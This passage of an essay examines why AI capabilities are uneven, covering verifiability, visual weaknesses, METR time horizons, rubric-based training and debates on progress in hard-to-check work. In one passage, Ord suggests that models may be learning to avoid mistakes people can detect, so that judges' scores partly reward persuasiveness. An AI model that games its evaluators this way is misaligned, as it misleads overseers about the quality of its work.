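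*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports a method that raised the success rates of base models from three families, both at one attempt and at 256. The researchers used repeated sampling to find problems at the edge of a model's ability, gave the model guidance from a teacher on those problems and harder ones, and then used reinforcement learning to consolidate what it had learned. This shows that the edge of a model's ability can move, but the teacher supplied what the model lacked, so the result supports the importance of coverage at least as much as RLVR.

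*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) cites evidence that training narrows a model's abilities and evidence that longer training can lead to solutions beyond the base model's reach. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) still described the question as debated. The answer may well depend on how long the training runs and which problems it includes, in which case no general verdict on RLVR is possible.

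### Weak faculties

A model might fail at a checkable task for reasons other than missing data on the topic. Some failures involve a faculty, such as vision, and occur across many topics. The best measurements of these failures come from *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a set of 544 questions that Google researchers published in November. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Every question has an answer that a grader can mark objectively.

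The questions come in families of four close variants. Each family starts from a question that at least one of five leading models had got wrong at least once in four tries. A question also had to be easy to explain, solvable without expertise, and surprising for a strong model to fail. Of the 18 models tested, the best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. So the best models could nearly always do these tasks but did not do them every time, a difference the car-wash question cannot show.

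Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. That share depends partly on how many questions involved pictures, and the exam can't show how often models fail at simple tasks in general, because the researchers selected questions that models had failed. A more informative result is that letting models reason for longer helped far less with visual questions than with text and symbols. This is what one would expect if the model never took in the relevant detail, since more reasoning can't recover the colour of a letter that it misread at the start. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses on 2,876 visual questions that people find easy.

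Poor vision may itself come from poor coverage in the training data, if few training images came with descriptions as exact as "the third letter is yellow". But while a gap in coverage of Tlingit affects tasks in Tlingit, poor vision affects tasks across many subjects. A model may misread an engineering diagram, a medical chart or a photograph of mugs, however much it has read about those subjects.

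Mollick describes such weaknesses as bottlenecks in his newsletter. An AI system is only as useful for a job as the weakest ability the job requires, so it may be superhuman at most of the work and still unable to finish. Fixing one bottleneck can move the frontier suddenly, because it opens up every job that the bottleneck was holding back. A checker is not much help in finding the bottleneck. A model that misreads one figure in a chart and then reasons perfectly gets the same zero for its final answer as a model that reads the chart correctly and reasons badly.

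## 2025 to 2026: task length and work that is hard to check

Task length is the other main alternative to verifiability as an explanation for jaggedness, because a longer task gives a model more chances to misread a figure or lose track of what it is doing. Some apparent jaggedness might come from comparing short tasks with long ones.

### How METR measures length

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, developed the usual measure, the time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, collected 170 software and research tasks and timed skilled professionals on most of them. The shortest took a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. A longer one, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, took eight hours. Each AI system then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted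 a curve to its results:

probability of success = σ(β × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the system's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is 50%.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) puts the average β on these tasks at roughly 0.6. At that value, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a two-hour horizon would complete about 80% of 24-minute tasks, 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the AI spends on it, which is usually much less.

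On this measure the horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling roughly every seven months. By early 2026 the tasks were becoming too short to measure the models well. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for a horizon of about a working week for recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, doubling every 3.6 months.

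The rate of growth is more trustworthy than any single horizon. METR (2026) timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January 2026 version of its tasks, and estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every alternative treatment of the human times, but that a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

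### What length explains

The time a task takes people predicts well whether AI will succeed at it. Kwa and colleagues collected data on tasks that take people from seconds to many hours, and the logarithm of that time accounted for about 80% of the variation in AI success rates.

Task length predicts success much less well over a narrow range. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than length must separate the tasks it always completed from those it always failed. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely changes between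 2 and 30 minutes of human time, though it climbs fairly steadily outside that range.

The bigger problem for length is that horizons differ greatly between domains. In July 2025 METR estimated horizons on benchmarks for several kinds of work. Horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and programming were all 50 to 200 minutes or more, and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, though they grew at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled about every 20 months. In a January 2026 METR note, one of the original paper's main authors wrote that time horizon "differs between domains by orders of magnitude".

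Task length therefore tracks difficulty within a domain, but it does not explain why a model could do an hour of mathematics and only a minute or two of clicking through a website. Verifiability doesn't explain it either, because benchmark tasks are nearly always easy to score, including those for computer use. In its note, METR attributes the gap partly to poor perception. On one computer-use benchmark, inaccurate mouse clicks appeared in 75% of the failures its developers examined. This looks like the kind of weakness models also show on visual exams, although they did badly on a second benchmark where they could read the page's underlying text.

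Kwa and colleagues also looked for differences within software. They scored the longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether a task was novel, had limited resources or took place in a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks of a given length, but they improved at similar rates on messier and tidier tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. This is good evidence that models were not advancing only on artificially neat problems. It is weaker evidence about work that is hard to check, because a program scored every task. METR later found that performance dropped substantially when graders assessed the work as a whole instead of running an automatic test.

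Work inside AI companies seems to be harder still. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own research work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because they compare projections with measurements and the companies may time tasks differently, but timing differences alone are unlikely to explain such large gaps.

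### Projects that a model can check for itself

In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued that ease of checking could greatly lengthen horizons even within software. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering), he estimated that public models had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and need few new ideas. That was about 20 times as long as their horizon on METR's tasks. He had expected it to be about four times as long.

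Greenblatt's evidence included a C compiler (a program that turns source code into instructions for a computer) that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself. He also ran two projects, each of which would take a person 3 to 30 years. After an hour or two of his guidance, the AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them, though the code was poor. Greenblatt did not disclose the tasks, so others can't check the estimate. He also thought the horizon at 90% reliability was far shorter, more like hours or days.

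Greenblatt's explanation is that checks help both during training and while the model works. An AI company can train a model against an automatic check, as verifier's law implies. While working, the model can also write tests, run them, fix whatever fails and repeat, so an early mistake need not ruin the project. Suppose a job has 100 steps and the model gets each right 98% of the time. Without checks, it finishes without an error in about 13% of attempts. If its tests catch nine errors in ten and it repairs those, the figure rises to about 82%, with no further training.

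Greenblatt accordingly ranked tasks in three groups. The top group contains tasks that the model can easily check for itself. The middle group contains tasks that a company can check during training but the model can't easily check while working, and the bottom group contains everything harder to check. He judged the drop from the top group to the middle one to be much larger than the drop from the middle to the bottom. If he is right, much of the benefit of verifiability comes after training, and Wei's law, which is about training, would not account for it.

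One commenter offered a different reading, which is that many of these projects are also easy to divide. To rebuild an existing program from its tests, someone can pick one failing test, look at how the original behaves, write the missing piece and run the other tests to check that nothing broke. A large team could finish the job even if each person stayed only a few days and knew little about the whole. The commenter therefore proposed measuring a project by how long each member of such a team would need to stay, which for these projects might be days or a week. METR treats its own tasks similarly, counting a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

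Greenblatt broadly agreed but added that a model able to do a week's work at a time could still have a large effect if many copies of it worked on a project.

Length, divisibility and verifiability are thus hard to separate in these examples. They are also connected, because the tests let a newcomer contribute safely. Greenblatt's third project, an AI research problem, offers a rough comparison. Its results were also easy to verify, but other people had already optimised the solution heavily, so progress depended on good ideas. The AI made between a few days and a little over a week of progress on it, compared with months on the software projects. This suggests that easy verification alone is not enough, though we can't tell from one hard problem how much of the difference came from divisibility.

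Models can also sometimes succeed without dividing the work. In July 2026, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, told Rob Wiblin in an interview that AI's disproof of Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture was impressive because it connected two areas of mathematics that nobody had known were related. Mathematicians can check such a proof, but a crowd of people who each understood one part would have struggled to find the connection.

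### Is work that is hard to check improving?

If verifiability were the main driver of progress, AI should improve slowly at work that needs human judgement. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests this better than most benchmarks. It gives AI agents real paid freelance projects, and people judge whether each result is at least as good as a professional's. At launch, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

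That is a very large gain in 13 months on work that no program can grade, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that progress stops where work can't be checked automatically. Verifiability may still matter, since freelance projects often contain parts that a model can check, such as whether a file opens or a page displays properly. Better vision and better use of software would also raise the score.

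Other results from the same month were less favourable. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees. METR's November update included two tests of judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

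These results show what models can do, but not how fast they are improving. Pass/fail scoring can miss years of improvement below the pass mark, as a researcher demonstrated in 2026 by giving one task to 12 models released over three years. The task was to reproduce an experiment from *AI safety via debate*, a 2018 paper by Irving, Christiano and Amodei. In the experiment, two programs debate which digit a handwritten image shows, one defending the true answer and the other a false one. They take turns revealing pixels to a judge, which sees only six before it decides.

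The researcher wrote 14 requirements for a correct reproduction and counted how many each attempt met, with three attempts per model. The number met had been rising since GPT-3.5, but almost every attempt failed as a whole until GPT-5, so the ability seemed to appear suddenly. By GPT-5.6, all three attempts substantially reproduced the experiment.

The researcher concluded from this that a task can look unverifiable because the attempts are too poor to grade. In 2023 every attempt was badly wrong, so a checker would have had almost nothing to distinguish. Once models produced partial solutions, a checker could use the same 14 requirements to tell better attempts from worse ones. The argument is persuasive for this kind of task, but it rests on a single example that was mostly programming and had a published experiment to compare against. Someone judging a new research direction has no correct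 version from which to write such requirements.

### Rubrics and model judges

Companies can use the same technique to train models. A rubric lists specific requirements for a piece of work, and another model judges whether the work meets each one. For example, a legal memo might need to identify the right statute, state the deadline and mention the main exception. The reward for each attempt is the share of requirements it meets.

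This helps with a problem RLVR has when every attempt fails. If one attempt at the debate experiment meets 9 of the 14 requirements and another meets 5, a pass-or-fail checker gives both zero. The rubric gives them rewards of 0.64 and 0.36, which average 0.5, so training favours the first attempt and discourages the second.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports a related result. Researchers gave AI agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and created the scoring rubric, and the agents designed all the experiments. A score of 0% meant doing no better than the weak supervisor alone, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week, while the agents reached 97% after 800 combined hours.

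A good scoring system let agents improve at open-ended research by trial and error. But it did not capture everything that mattered, since the method the agents found did not transfer cleanly to full-scale production models.

In another test, Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked models what to do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared their suggestions with the human's choice. This judge preferred the best model's suggestion 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Seeing the outcome makes the judge more reliable, but it may share blind spots with the models it judged, since all were versions of Claude. The test also used only moments when the human had chosen badly.

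Rubrics also make verifier's law harder to refute. The preparation that Wei described, such as writing an answer key, sometimes helps only partly. For example, a list of famous Dutch footballers helps someone check answers to "Name a Dutch soccer player", but it doesn't include every correct answer. A defender of the law can say that a rubric made essays verifiable if a model gets better at them, or that the rubric was bad if it doesn't. To test the law, someone would have to rate how verifiable each task is before training begins, using the checks available then, and compare the ratings with later progress.

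It would also help to split "hard to verify" tasks into those that are expensive to check and those that have no agreed standard. Whether a change makes a full-scale training run more efficient has a definite answer, but finding it takes a costly experiment. Companies can spend more, run smaller trials or build simulations. With a novel, a hundred paid critics could still disagree about whether it is good, and anyone writing a rubric to settle the matter would have to choose one opinion. AI will probably advance much sooner on tasks that are only expensive to check, and a single scale of verifiability hides this difference.

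### Whether the unevenness will last

Anthropic's essay is optimistic about progress on harder-to-check work. It says that every capability the company can measure, including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks, "has so far followed the same curve". On the most open-ended programming work, the success rate, again judged by Claude, rose 50 percentage points in six months to reach 76% in May 2026.

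The claim covers only what Anthropic can measure, which leaves out the abilities most likely to break the pattern. METR's doubling times range from about three months for contest mathematics to 20 months for self-driving, which shows that progress can be exponential in every domain and still be much faster in some. Anthropic acknowledges large gaps in models' judgement about which goals to pursue, and considers it unclear whether current methods will close them.

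Ord is more doubtful. In the interview with Wiblin, he suggested that models have become better at avoiding mistakes that people can detect, so their answers may be getting vaguer instead of more accurate. If he is right, rising scores from human or model judges partly measure persuasiveness. His larger uncertainty is whether AI research advances mainly through many small improvements, which current models may manage, or through rare creative ideas, which he thinks they haven't yet shown they can produce. Anthropic's essay argues that most progress comes from small improvements. Both sides accept that models are good at incremental work with clear feedback, but they disagree about how far that will take them. Wing VC's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as 90% sure of AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten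 years, with unverifiable tasks as his main remaining uncertainty.

Toner, of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, expects the unevenness to continue even if AI eventually surpasses people at most things. People who expect the unevenness to disappear often argue that AI will automate AI research and then fix its own weaknesses. Toner accepts that they may be right, but thinks the order in which abilities arrive, and the time between them, will matter a great deal in the meantime.

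Most of Toner's reasons, such as adversaries and physical work, have nothing to do with checking. Another reason is missing context, because much office work depends on unwritten knowledge. She describes a colleague who manages research finances through several awkward university systems, some with out-of-date instructions, and who has to know whom to ask for help or an exception.

METR's data suggest that such knowledge saves a lot of time. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors a small set of real fixes to make in METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained it. AI agents performed about as well as expected for tasks that take as long as the contractors needed, rather than the maintainers.
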